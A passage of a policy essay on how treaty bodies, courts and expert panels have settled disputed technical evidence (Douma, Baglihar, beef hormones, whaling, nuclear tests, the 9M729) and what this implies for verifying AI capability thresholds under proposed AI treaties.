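Two months later, an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer who had worked on the case in Syria, leaked. He had compared the damage to the cylinders with the damage to the buildings and concluded that someone had more likely placed both cylinders by hand. The published report interpreted the damage the opposite way, based on studies by outside experts. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, explained that Henderson's document suggested who was responsible and therefore fell outside the mission's mandate, and that the secretariat had kept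 it for the new attribution team. This followed the rules, but it allowed the mission to publish one account of how the cylinders got there while leaving a rival account to another team.

In November 2019 WikiLeaks published an email from a second inspector, who had helped draft an earlier version of the report. He complained that editors had removed important facts. The original draft had noted that the samples contained only very small amounts of chlorine compounds, and that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine exposure well.

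Arias ordered an inquiry into the leaks. In February 2020 it reported that both men had breached their duty of confidentiality. It also played down their roles, noting that Henderson had not been a member of the mission and that the second inspector had left the organisation in August 2018, before most of the analysis was done. Arias said the two were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. The inquiry was not set up to decide whether Henderson was right about the cylinders.

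The dispute moved to the Security Council, where Russia invited Bustani to speak for the dissenters in October 2020. Western members blocked him from giving his statement. Governments mostly took the side that matched their position on Syria.

In January 2023 the attribution team published its own report on Douma. The team considered 66 witness statements and 70 environmental and biomedical samples, and commissioned new studies of how the cylinders hit the buildings and how the gas spread. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 named people. It also investigated whether the attack had been staged and found no credible evidence that it was. The report answers Henderson much more fully than the inquiry did, and makes his conclusion unlikely. Sceptics could still object that the team belonged to the secretariat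 they had accused.

Nobody can now repeat the most important measurements. According to Jakob, Syria told the OPCW in July 2021 that an attack on a military site had destroyed the two cylinders the month before. Inspectors had last seen the cylinders elsewhere and had told Syria not to move them without written permission.

In this respect a disputed AI test should be easier to handle. If an engineer in the secretariat thought that the model had found the password in a badly written prompt, another team could correct the prompt and rerun the test, provided somebody had kept the model and the harness. The secretariat would also need a way to record the engineer's objection. The Convention's rules for ordinary inspections let inspectors attach differing observations to their report, but the published report on Douma contained none. An AI treaty could give engineers the right to attach objections,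 and require the secretariat to answer each one in writing before the council votes. State B would certainly quote the published objections, but a leaked objection would help its case more.

### The same votes under different rules

The same votes can be enough to pass a decision under the IAEA Board's rule but not under the OPCW Council's, because many governments would rather abstain than accuse another government.

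| Decision | For, against, abstaining | Share of votes cast | Share of all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board on North Korea, 1993 | 28–2–4 | 93% | 80% |
| OPCW Council on Bustani, March 2002 (failed) | 17–5–18 | 77% | 41% |
| OPCW Conference on Bustani, April 2002 | 48–7–43 | 87% | 33% |
| IAEA Board on Iran, 2005 | 22–1–12 | 96% | 63% |
| IAEA Board on Syria, 2011 | 17–6–11 | 74% | 49% |
| OPCW Conference on the attribution team, 2018 | 82–24–27 | 77% | 42% |
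| OPCW Council on Syria, 2020 | 29–3–9 | 91% | 71% |
| OPCW Conference on Syria, 2021 | 87–15–34 | 85% | 45% |
| IAEA Board on Iran, 2025 | 19–3–11 | 86% | 54% |
| IAEA Board's report on Iran, 2026 | 23–3–8 | 88% | 66% |

All ten proposals won more than two-thirds of the votes cast, but only two had the support of two-thirds of all members. Under the OPCW Council's rule, the IAEA Board would have needed votes from 24 of its 35 members. The 2025 finding on Iran would have fallen five votes short, and the 2026 decision to report it to the Security Council would have fallen one short.

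Governments might have voted differently under another rule. An IAEA member can abstain on Iran knowing that the resolution will pass anyway. If its abstention could defeat the resolution, the sponsors would lobby it much harder, and it might give in. The sponsors might also weaken the text. The IAEA's rule makes a finding easier to obtain, but it also lets the accused state say, as Iran did, that a large part of the Board withheld its support.

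In a dispute over an AI model, most council members would probably have no laboratory able to check the result and would not want to offend the United States or China, so many would abstain. Under the OPCW Council's rule, those abstentions would block a finding against State B even if the evidence was good. Under the IAEA's rule, a small group of State A's allies could pass such a finding on weak evidence.

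The drafters of an AI treaty could set different majorities for different steps. Article IX makes an inspection hard to stop, but a finding against the inspected state needs 28 votes. Their treaty could similarly let a joint test go ahead unless three-quarters of the council objected, and require two-thirds of all members for a finding of non-compliance. A government that did not want to accuse State B could still allow the test by doing nothing.

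## Neutral experts, courts and states that judge for themselves

Governments on the IAEA Board and the OPCW Council vote on what inspectors report, and political ties often influence their votes. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid such a vote by sending disputed results to a neutral technical expert or a court, or by letting each government draw its own conclusions from shared data. Governments have tried all three approaches in disputes over dams, beef, whales, nuclear tests and missiles.

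### An engineer's ruling on a dam

The 1960 Indus Waters Treaty, brokered by the World Bank, gives Pakistan most of the water in three rivers that reach it through Indian-administered territory. India may build hydroelectric plants upstream, but the treaty limits their design so that India cannot hold back too much water. Applying those limits takes engineering judgment. For example, a plant's water intake must be at the highest level consistent with "satisfactory and economical construction and operation".

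Commissioners from the two countries try to settle disagreements first. If they fail, "differences" over 23 listed technical questions can go to a neutral expert, who must be a highly qualified engineer. "Disputes", such as whether a country has broken the treaty and owes compensation, go to a court of arbitration made up of lawyers and engineers. The expert's decision on a matter is final, and even a court of arbitration must accept it.

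In January 2005 Pakistan requested an expert for the Baglihar dam, which India was building on the Chenab river. The World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss professor, who ruled in February 2007. A record from the Parliament of India lists his figures alongside those of the two governments.

| | Pakistan | India | Lafitte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest flood the dam must withstand (cubic metres per second) | 14,900 | 16,500 | 16,500 |
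| Height of the dam wall above the full water level (metres) | 0.84 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Water the plant may hold back for power generation (million cubic metres) | 6.22 | 37.5 | 32.56 |

Lafitte found that neither government's limit on stored water met the treaty's criteria, and he did not simply split the difference. His own limit was 13% below India's figure but more than five times Pakistan's. The two sides also disagreed over whether the spillway, which lets floodwater past the dam, should have gates. The Court of Arbitration's *Award on Issues of General Interpretation of the Indus Waters Treaty* (2025) quotes his analysis of 13,000 spillways around the world, in which he found that 89% of those built for floods above 14,000 cubic metres per second had gates. A political council could hardly have done this work, and would probably have chosen between India's numbers and Pakistan's.

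Both governments accepted the ruling. The Embassy of India's *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert* (2007) said that Lafitte had upheld the dam's overall design. Business Recorder's *Baglihar Dam and Hydroelectric Project*, a Pakistani commentary, said that each country could declare victory.

### When the lawyers disagreed with the engineer

The part of the ruling that let India wash silt out of the Baglihar reservoir did not last. Himalayan rivers carry a lot of silt, which engineers can wash out of a reservoir by lowering the water. Lafitte approved this as necessary maintenance, although it meant lowering the water about 17 metres below the minimum level for generating power. Pakistan worried that India would gain more control over the river if it could empty and refill its reservoirs.

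In February 2013, a court of arbitration ruled in a case about another Indian dam, Kishenganga, that the treaty forbids lowering the water below that level except in an unforeseen emergency, and that silt buildup does not count as one. The ruling exempted plants already in operation, so India could flush out silt this way at Baglihar but not at Kishenganga. A month later, Pakistan's commissioner told his Indian counterpart that Pakistan did not consider Lafitte's interpretation of the treaty valid, according to slides from a later hearing at the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administers such cases.

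Lafitte had considered how engineers keep a dam working, while the arbitrators considered what the two countries had agreed to. An AI dispute could easily divide experts from lawyers in the same way. An expert might treat extra training as a normal part of elicitation because attackers would use it, but a court might hold that the treaty covers only the model as its developer released it.

The Court of Arbitration added in 2025 that an expert's decision binds the parties only for the plant and the points they referred to him, and cannot serve as guidance for other plants. That limit may be tolerable for dams, which last for decades, but AI companies may replace a model within months, and Lafitte's ruling took 25 months from Pakistan's request. If an expert's choice of harness did not carry over to the next model, State A and State B would have the same argument after every release. An AI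 treaty could instead make rulings on testing methods binding for later models until the parties change them.

### Ten years of argument over who decides

Since 2016 India and Pakistan have disagreed about whether Pakistan's objections to two dams, Kishenganga and Ratle, are technical or legal. Pakistan had asked for a neutral expert in 2015, but in August 2016 it requested a court of arbitration instead. India asked for a neutral expert that October. The World Bank, which helps to appoint both the expert and the court, called the situation "unprecedented" and paused the process in December.

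The pause lasted until March 2022, and India finished the Kishenganga plant in the meantime. The Bank then let both proceedings go ahead but warned that this would cause practical and legal problems. Later that year it appointed a French engineer, Michel Lino, as neutral expert and chose the chair of the court. India has not appointed the two arbitrators it is entitled to, so the court has five members instead of seven.

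The court decided in July 2023 that it had jurisdiction, and Lino, the neutral expert, decided in January 2025 that he did too. The treaty lets Lino decide whether a question is on his list and lets the court decide its own jurisdiction, but it has no clear rule for when both claim the same case. The court offered to coordinate with Lino, but India objected and Lino declined. India took part only in Lino's proceedings because it considers the court illegal. The court therefore had to reconstruct India's arguments from earlier cases, and its site visit was to a Pakistani plant.

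In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and put the treaty "in abeyance". The court ruled in June that India's decision did not end its jurisdiction. In August it issued a general interpretation of the treaty requiring India to "let flow" the western rivers for Pakistan's use, as Dawn's *Govt hails Hague court's award saying India must 'let flow' waters* (2025) reports. On 15 May 2026 it issued a further award on how much water a plant may hold back, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026).

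The court issued its most important ruling on 31 August 2026. Latif (2026) reports in *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan* that the judges unanimously found the treaty fully in force. According to Daily Sabah's *Int'l panel rules India to comply with water-sharing with Pakistan*, they reasoned that the terrorism allegations, even if true, would not be a material breach of a treaty about water. India replied that the court's pronouncements "will have no effect" on its projects.

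Ranjan notes in *India and Pakistan's water treaty was active for more than six decades* that the court cannot compel India to comply, and that India has sped up work on several dams since suspending the treaty. India said on 20 November that its position was unchanged, according to *MEA says Indus Waters Treaty stance unchanged as Pakistan minister attends SCO* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

Lino's case is also still open. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)* lists a timetable he revised in July 2026 and instructions for modelling specialists. Pakistan's foreign ministry said that India, which had asked for the expert, did not attend his November 2025 proceedings in Vienna. His final decision is due in July 2027, nearly eleven years after the two requests.

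In its August ruling, the court ordered India not to pour concrete above certain levels on Ratle's dam wall and water intake until 90 days after Lino's decision, but left it free to do other work. A useful equivalent for AI could let State B's company keep selling access to a disputed model during a joint test but forbid it to publish the weights, because publication can't be undone.

### How far judges defer to scientists

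Most international courts have no engineers as judges, and their judges are reluctant to decide which scientist is right. Instead, they often ask whether a government's scientific case is good enough for the government to rely on.

The best-known version of this test is a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute over the European Union's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The EU lost a case in 1998 because it had not properly assessed the risk, and the United States and Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs. The EU then obtained new studies, kept the ban and demanded an end to the tariffs. A WTO panel consulted scientists and concluded that the studies did not justify the ban.

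In *Continued Suspension* (2008), the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from WTO panels, overturned that conclusion. It said a panel should decide only whether a government's risk assessment rests on "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence", not whether the assessment is correct. The science has to come from a qualified and respected source and meet the standards of its field, but it can be a minority view. The panel also has to check that the assessment's conclusions justify what the government did.

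The Appellate Body also criticised the panel for choosing two advisers who had taken part in the international evaluations of hormones that the EU was disputing. An AI tribunal would find it even harder to recruit independent advisers, since many of the people who know how to test the most capable models work for AI companies or national evaluators.

The Appellate Body did not decide whether the beef ban was justified. The United States and the EU settled the following year, with the EU agreeing to import more hormone-free beef.

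When judges apply the WTO test to two conflicting evaluations, who wins can depend on whose decision they are reviewing. Suppose State A bans State B's model from its market because State A's laboratory measured 6 successes in 10, while State B's equally respectable evaluation found 3 in 10. If State B challenges the ban, the judges will review State A's evaluation and uphold the ban if the work was competent. If State A instead accuses State B of allowing a forbidden model, State B can rely on its own evaluation and will win.

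This deference suits trade law, because WTO members may choose how much risk to accept. One country can refuse hormone-treated beef while another allows it. But states would adopt a common AI threshold because they did not want each government to choose its own. The WTO test would still help exclude poor evidence, such as a score from a harness that the laboratory refuses to disclose.

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) assessed the scientific evidence without appointing its own experts. Argentina claimed that a pulp mill in Uruguay was polluting the river between the two countries. Both governments submitted large amounts of conflicting data, and some of their scientists appeared as counsel, so the other side could not cross-examine them. The judges said they would have preferred these scientists to testify as witnesses.

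The ICJ found that Uruguay had failed to notify and consult Argentina properly before authorising the mill, but that Argentina had not proved harmful pollution. The judges rejected Argentina's argument that a precautionary approach put the burden of proof on Uruguay. In an AI case, State A might therefore have to prove that a model crossed the threshold, unless the treaty set a different rule.

Two judges, Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, dissented because they thought the ICJ could not assess complex scientific evidence properly without expert help. Al-Khasawneh now sits on the Indus court of arbitration, where his four colleagues include a hydrologist and a former head of an Australian river commission.

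The ICJ took a more practical approach in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). An international convention let governments issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, despite a ban on commercial whaling. Japan's programme targeted about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a season. Australia called it commercial whaling in disguise.

The judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, without trying to settle what whale scientists should study. Japan had done little to examine methods that do not kill whales, and its own expert witness conceded that its scientists had not always explained their sample sizes clearly. Japan also kept the same aims and targets when it was catching far fewer whales, with only 103 minke whales caught in the 2012–13 season. The ICJ ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits were not for purposes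 of scientific research.

Judges could question an AI laboratory in much the same way. State B's testers would have to explain why they chose only ten runs, when so few runs leave a lot to chance. If they claimed to have measured the most the model could do, the judges could ask why they had tried only one harness. Judges can assess these answers without knowing the model's true ability. But if both states' laboratories had good answers, the judges would still have two reasonable evaluations with different results.

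Governments also find ways around courts. Japan cancelled its Antarctic hunt for one season and then began a new research programme with a smaller quota. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission. States can also decide from the start that judges will not hear the most serious accusations, as they did when they exempted some IAEA Board findings from arbitration.

At the WTO, the United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear new appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, which leaves the ruling without legal force. The United States did this in January 2023, after panels rejected its national security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs. State A would probably also invoke national security to defend a ban on a foreign AI model. The EU, China and some other WTO members have set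 up a substitute appeal process for disputes among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

### Shared data without a verdict

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is not in force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. But an organisation in Vienna already runs a network of about 300 monitoring stations. The stations record ground tremors and sound in the oceans and air, and some collect radioactive particles. Analysts combine the signals into bulletins that give the time, place and size of each event, and they screen out events that look natural. Signatory states can get the bulletins and the raw data.

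The member states, not the organisation, decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The treaty's protocol leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to them. Governments without their own monitoring network can therefore check an accusation themselves, which most could not have done in the dispute over Soviet test yields.

Shared data are less helpful when the signal is weak. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the size at which the network can reliably identify a nuclear test, and he said nobody could establish their cause with confidence from those data alone. American officials still maintained that there had been an explosion.

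If the treaty were in force, any member could request an inspection of the site, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council would have to approve it. Getting more evidence would therefore require a vote, even though each government reaches its own verdict.

An AI organisation could likewise run agreed tests on declared models and send every government the logs and scores. This would probably be the easiest kind of body to create, because no government would have to accept anyone else's verdict. State A and State B would at least be arguing about the same runs. But seismic waves cross borders, while a model inside State B's data centre may leave nothing for a foreign station to record, so the organisation would depend on State B to supply the model. If the result was close to the threshold, the two governments could also disagree indefinitely about how to read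 it.

### The range of the 9M729

The United States and Russia had no shared data when they disagreed about whether the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile, violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The 1987 treaty banned their land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km.

The treaty defined range differently for new types of ballistic and cruise missile. A ballistic missile's range was the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it. A cruise missile's range was how far it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel, whether or not anyone had flown it that far. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to make a similar choice between the best score any tester has recorded and the best score the model could achieve.

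The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but did not name the 9M729 until 2017. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained the accusation. Russia had first tested the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher. The treaty allowed such tests for missiles not meant for use on land. Russia then tested the same missile to less than 500 km from a mobile land launcher. No single test looked like a violation, but together they showed that Russia had a forbidden missile. The American government did not publish the flight data, which might have revealed how it had tracked the tests.

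Russia said the missile could fly no more than 480 km. In January 2019 it invited foreign officers and journalists to see a launcher and the missile's container near Moscow. American officials stayed away, objecting that a display could not show the missile's range. Russia also accused the United States of violations, including one involving missile-defence launchers in Romania.

The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and its only forum was a joint commission in which neither government could outvote the other. America's NATO allies endorsed the accusation in December 2018, and the Dutch government said it had confirmed the violation from its own information. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Its reasons included both the 9M729 and President Trump's complaint that China, which was not a party, could build as many such missiles as it liked.

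In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters that Russia had fired the 9M729 missile at Ukraine 23 times since August, and that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Ukraine is not a neutral witness, but if its account is correct, the missile's range is more than double what Russia had claimed.

A neutral body might have reached that conclusion years earlier by measuring the fuel tank or watching a test flight. Russia could have refused both, and a ruling might not have persuaded it to give up the missile. But a ruling would have given governments outside NATO a better basis for judgment than Washington's word or Moscow's.

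### The case for keeping politics out

Peter Haas, an American political scientist, gave an influential account of how experts influence international politics. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), he described networks of specialists who share beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a commitment to solving it. His best-known example was the Mediterranean, where scientists from countries often hostile to one another helped persuade their governments to cooperate against pollution. In *When Does Power Listen to Truth?* (2004), he argued that scientists have more influence when they develop a consensus independently of governments and before politicians debate policy.

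The Baglihar ruling supports this view. Lafitte gave reasons that other engineers could check, and he owed neither government his job. OPCW members, by contrast, could punish their director-general, who headed the technical staff, by voting to remove him without proving that he had done anything wrong. A panel of AI evaluators with long, secure appointments could probably agree on many things that a council would argue about for years, such as whether a model had exploited a bug or a harness had crashed.

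National evaluators have already behaved a little like one of Haas's networks. When Singapore's mathematics score looked wrong in the first joint exercise, the British and American teams helped to find the cause. But China's evaluators are not in that network, and its members share more than scientific methods. Haas's definition includes shared values, so State B could reasonably ask whose values the network holds.

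### The case for deciding openly

In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, but the Americans wanted seven. Seismologists had calculated neither number, and an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence and strategy publication, argues that both were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed the inspections.

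The philosopher Richard Rudner argued more generally in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a question of values. An engineer who certifies that a model is below the threshold has in effect decided how to weigh the harm of a cyberattack against the harm of a false accusation.

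Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report how probable it is and let others decide whether to act on it. This works fairly well for chance error. A statistician could tell the council that, given State A's 6 successes in 10 and certain assumptions, there was a 73% probability that the model crossed the line, and the council could decide whether that was enough.

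It works much less well for elicitation, because nobody knows how to reliably estimate the probability that a better harness exists. A team that stops looking after two weeks has judged that two weeks is enough. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg used the word "trans-science" for questions that sound scientific but that science cannot answer in practice. He noted that directly testing whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate by half a percent would take about 8 billion mice. How much a model could do with the best possible harness is the same kind of question.

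In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, examined the expert committees that advise American regulators. She found that the committees could not keep science and policy apart, and that officials, scientists and companies negotiated over which questions counted as science and which as policy. This matters because calling a question scientific shifts some control over it from the public to experts.

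The Indus dispute fits her account well. India wanted an engineer to decide after an engineer had approved most of its design at Baglihar, and Pakistan wanted a court to decide after a court had sided with it on silt. Each government may have sincerely believed its own description of the questions, but each also had a practical reason to prefer it. State A and State B would have similar reasons to argue over whether the choice of harness was technical or legal.

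Deciding openly also has a drawback. The votes on Iran and Syria suggest that if governments debate how much elicitation a fair test requires while a particular model is awaiting a ruling, they will mostly argue about that model rather than the standard.

### Experts find the facts, states decide the consequences

Many institutions try to combine the two approaches by having experts report the facts and politicians decide what to do about them. In *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), the US National Research Council recommended that regulators clearly distinguish between assessing a risk and deciding how to manage it, but advised against putting the two jobs in separate organisations. It recognised that experts constantly have to make choices the evidence does not settle, such as how to use animal tests to estimate the danger to people. It therefore wanted guidelines for those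 choices that would apply to every substance.

In an AI treaty, such guidelines would cover elicitation. Before they knew which models would fail, governments would decide who may test a model, with what budget and for how long, and whether testers may remove its refusals. The technical secretariat or a neutral expert would then apply the rules and report a success rate with its margin of error, and the council would decide on the consequences. War on the Rocks similarly suggests that the parties to an agreement on training runs settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it.

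This would not remove all the politics. If the treaty forbids a success rate of 50% and the secretariat reports 70% over 1,000 runs, nearly everyone can see that the limit has been broken. The OPCW's inspectors in Douma had the same difficulty when they reported on gas cylinders without being allowed to say who was responsible. State B, unable to dispute the consequence, would attack the experts or their methods. An appeal limited to whether the testers had followed the agreed rules, along the lines of the *Whaling* judgment, would let State B challenge real errors without reopening the rules.

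The guidelines would also go out of date. Testers may have much better harnesses within a year, and somebody will have to decide whether the official test should use them. By then governments will know which models an update would put over the line. If the secretariat decides, its experts are setting policy again. If the council decides, State A's allies can vote for a harness because State B's model scores higher with it. Applying each update only to models released afterwards would remove much of that temptation, but a model already in use could then stay legal after everyone knew it crossed the line.

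## What proposed AI agreements and existing AI bodies provide

No government has agreed to guidelines for elicitation, or to let anyone apply them to its companies' models. But two draft treaties are detailed enough to show what might happen to a disputed model. Both come from people linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt work on artificial superintelligence because its researchers expect the technology to kill everyone.

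*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reuses much of the draft treaty's text but puts different states in charge. In both, the drafters warn that they are not experts in international law and that many of the numbers are guesses, so some of the gaps are probably just unfinished work.

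### Why the drafts limit computation

Both drafts forbid training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The limit for further training of an existing model is 10^23. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 must report it first. Neither draft sets a behavioural threshold like the 50% success rate in the case of State A and State B.

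The drafts define superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which no laboratory could safely test for. So they presume that unauthorised training above the limit is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the finished model can do. An accuser has to show how much computation the developer used, but doesn't have to prove anything about the model's abilities.

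Computation is also easier to monitor because, as Scher and colleagues note, training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Under both drafts, every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to move to declared sites that inspectors can visit.

Scher and colleagues also argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and they cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. The example is odd because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on what 150 kilotons meant but not on how to measure it from a distance. Limits on computation should cause fewer disputes over measurement because inspectors would be inside the data centre. But if a government ran a hidden data centre, its rivals would again have to estimate the amount of computation from outside.

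### What evaluations are for

Under *Article XIII* of the book's draft, an international agency can test legally trained models, and it uses the results to decide whether the computation limits need to change. Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue even under a ban on research into better training methods. They say a new way of prompting could make an old model much better at an important test. The drafts' definition of training methods leaves out prompting because it doesn't change a model's weights. Engineers could therefore keep finding better prompts, and the agency would have to keep retesting old models.

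If the results are alarming, the agency's Director-General can immediately lower the computation limit for 30 days, after which the change needs approval from a council of states. The new limit would apply to every country, so nobody would have to accuse State B of anything, but it would affect only future training. The book's draft has no procedure for withdrawing a finished model whose training stayed within the limit, so State B's company could keep offering the disputed model.

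*Article IV* lets the agency order a pause during a training run if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft does not tie that phrase to any test, harness or score. A state can appeal if the agency takes too long to approve a training run, but the article mentions no appeal against a pause. The draft's general dispute procedure is for complaints about another state, and it is unclear whether a state could use it against the agency.

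Other governments would have little information for checking a result they doubted. Agency officials run the tests, and member states "may" receive a summary. Member states get no access to a model they didn't train unless its owner agrees. State B's company could therefore rerun the tests on its own model, but State A could not. However, if the agency decides that a declared training run broke the treaty, it must give all parties enough information to judge for themselves. Its Director-General can also release more if that might reduce the risk of human extinction.

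Scher and colleagues would instead give the United States and China unfiltered access to everything the technical body receives or generates. The two countries' laboratories could then examine the same logs, while all other member states might get only a summary.

### A council of fifteen

Under the book's draft treaty, an Executive Council of 15 states decides whether a party has broken the agreement. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France have permanent seats, as they do on the UN Security Council, and the other parties elect ten members for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto.

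The council could therefore find that a permanent member, such as the United States, had violated the treaty. If all fifteen members voted, eight votes would be enough. The council could then impose extra monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage and military strikes on data centres.

A finding might take even fewer votes. The quorum is ten members. The draft requires a majority of those "present and voting" to change technical rules, but only "a majority" for findings. If that also means a majority of those voting, three votes could be enough for a finding against a state when ten members attend and five abstain. If it means a majority of the whole council, a finding always needs eight votes. A special exemption for something like medical AI or self-driving cars needs two-thirds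 of the council, so permission for a harmless training run could require more votes than a recommendation to bomb a data centre.

No clause stops the accused state from voting on its own case. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes both the accused state and the state that requested the inspection when its council decides whether to stop a challenge inspection. The UN Charter also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement, though members have mostly ignored that rule.

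Letting both sides vote would usually make no difference, because State A's vote and State B's would cancel out. It matters more when a country without a seat accuses a permanent member, because only one side then has a vote. If seven members vote for the finding, seven including the accused vote against it and one abstains, the accused's own vote blocks a finding that would otherwise have passed by 7 to 6.

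The draft gives the accused state, State B, 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and 5 days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer doesn't satisfy the complaining state, State A, it can take the matter to the council, which has no deadline. The council may ask the secretariat for more documents, hold closed technical sessions and send inspectors. The draft does not provide for an appeal to a court or an arbitrator.

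The draft's challenge inspections follow the chemical weapons model but reverse its voting rule. An OPCW inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, while an AI inspection would need a majority in favour. If that means a majority of the whole council, abstentions could block an inspection. After approval, State B would have to open the site within 24 hours, compared with up to 108 hours under the chemical weapons rules. But the inspectors also need State B's approval. The agency is supposed to keep lists of inspectors the parties have already accepted, and without such a list State B could delay the inspection by rejecting one name after another.

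The five permanent members might not join on these terms. They would give an elected majority the power to take away hardware they consider vital to their security, and they are used to having a veto.

### A council of two

Scher and colleagues avoid that problem by starting with an Executive Council of only the United States and China. They say this reflects the two countries' lead in AI, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer states have to approve changes. Other powerful countries could join the council later.

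All "proactive" decisions of this council need consensus. Scher and colleagues do not define "proactive", and it is unclear whether it covers a finding that a member has broken the agreement. If it does, neither the United States nor China could be found in violation without its own consent. Challenge inspections explicitly require consensus, so either country could block them on its own territory. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions, presumably including an order to pause one of its own training runs.

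The draft gives the two countries more power over training that has not yet begun. Any run above 10^22 operations needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof and has to satisfy its country's main rival in advance. If the United States suspected a Chinese company of having built a forbidden model, it could not obtain a ruling, but it could block that company's next large training run, and China could immediately do the same to an American company.

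The United States and China would also each run their own verification, using their intelligence agencies. In practice each would reach its own conclusion, as signatories of the nuclear test ban do with shared seismic data. A third country would be in a much weaker position, because the two could condemn it together without giving it a vote.

The draft keeps the 36-hour deadline for acknowledging a complaint, which Beijing may find hard to meet. Carla Freeman, a China specialist, says in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (a Reuters report in The Straits Times) that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". In February 2023 Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon.

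### Acting before anyone has ruled

Under both drafts, a state may take Protective Actions without waiting for the council if it has "credible evidence" that somebody is developing superintelligence or is about to. These actions are meant to be a last resort after measures such as sanctions, except in an emergency. The acting state must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action afterwards.

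The state that wants to act first judges whether its own evidence is credible, and neither draft sets a standard for how strong that evidence must be. Review by the two-member council could be meaningless. If the United States bombed a data centre and the council needed consensus to condemn it, the United States would have to agree that it had been wrong.

Scher and colleagues hope that deadlines of hours and days are short enough for states to wait for a ruling, but the deadlines apply to the accused's answer, not to the ruling. A government that feared an imminent breakthrough would not know how long it was being asked to wait. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no treaty can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires. They argue, reasonably, that being open about the possible use of force deters cheating and lets them set limits on it.

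They list the June 2025 strikes on Iran among their precedents. The day before the strikes began, the IAEA Board had found that Iran had failed to cooperate, not that it was trying to build a bomb. A state could misuse a council ruling on the refusal of access to a data centre in the same way, by treating it as proof of a superintelligence project.

### Proposals for Washington and Beijing

The dialogue the two governments agreed on in September 2026 is much less ambitious. It has no means of verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. The article treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other.

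Several American institutes also propose starting with an exchange of information. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes regular discussions, without bargaining, of how to assess models, and would put off red lines until the two sides trust each other more. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes sharing methods of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. It warns that working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces have discussed incidents at sea since 1998. They think such talks survive when meetings are regular and the subject is narrow.

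An exchange like this needs no judge, because neither government promises to forbid anything. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, also wants the two countries to define a "genuine security threat" that would lead them to slow development. They would then need a way to decide whether a particular model met that definition.

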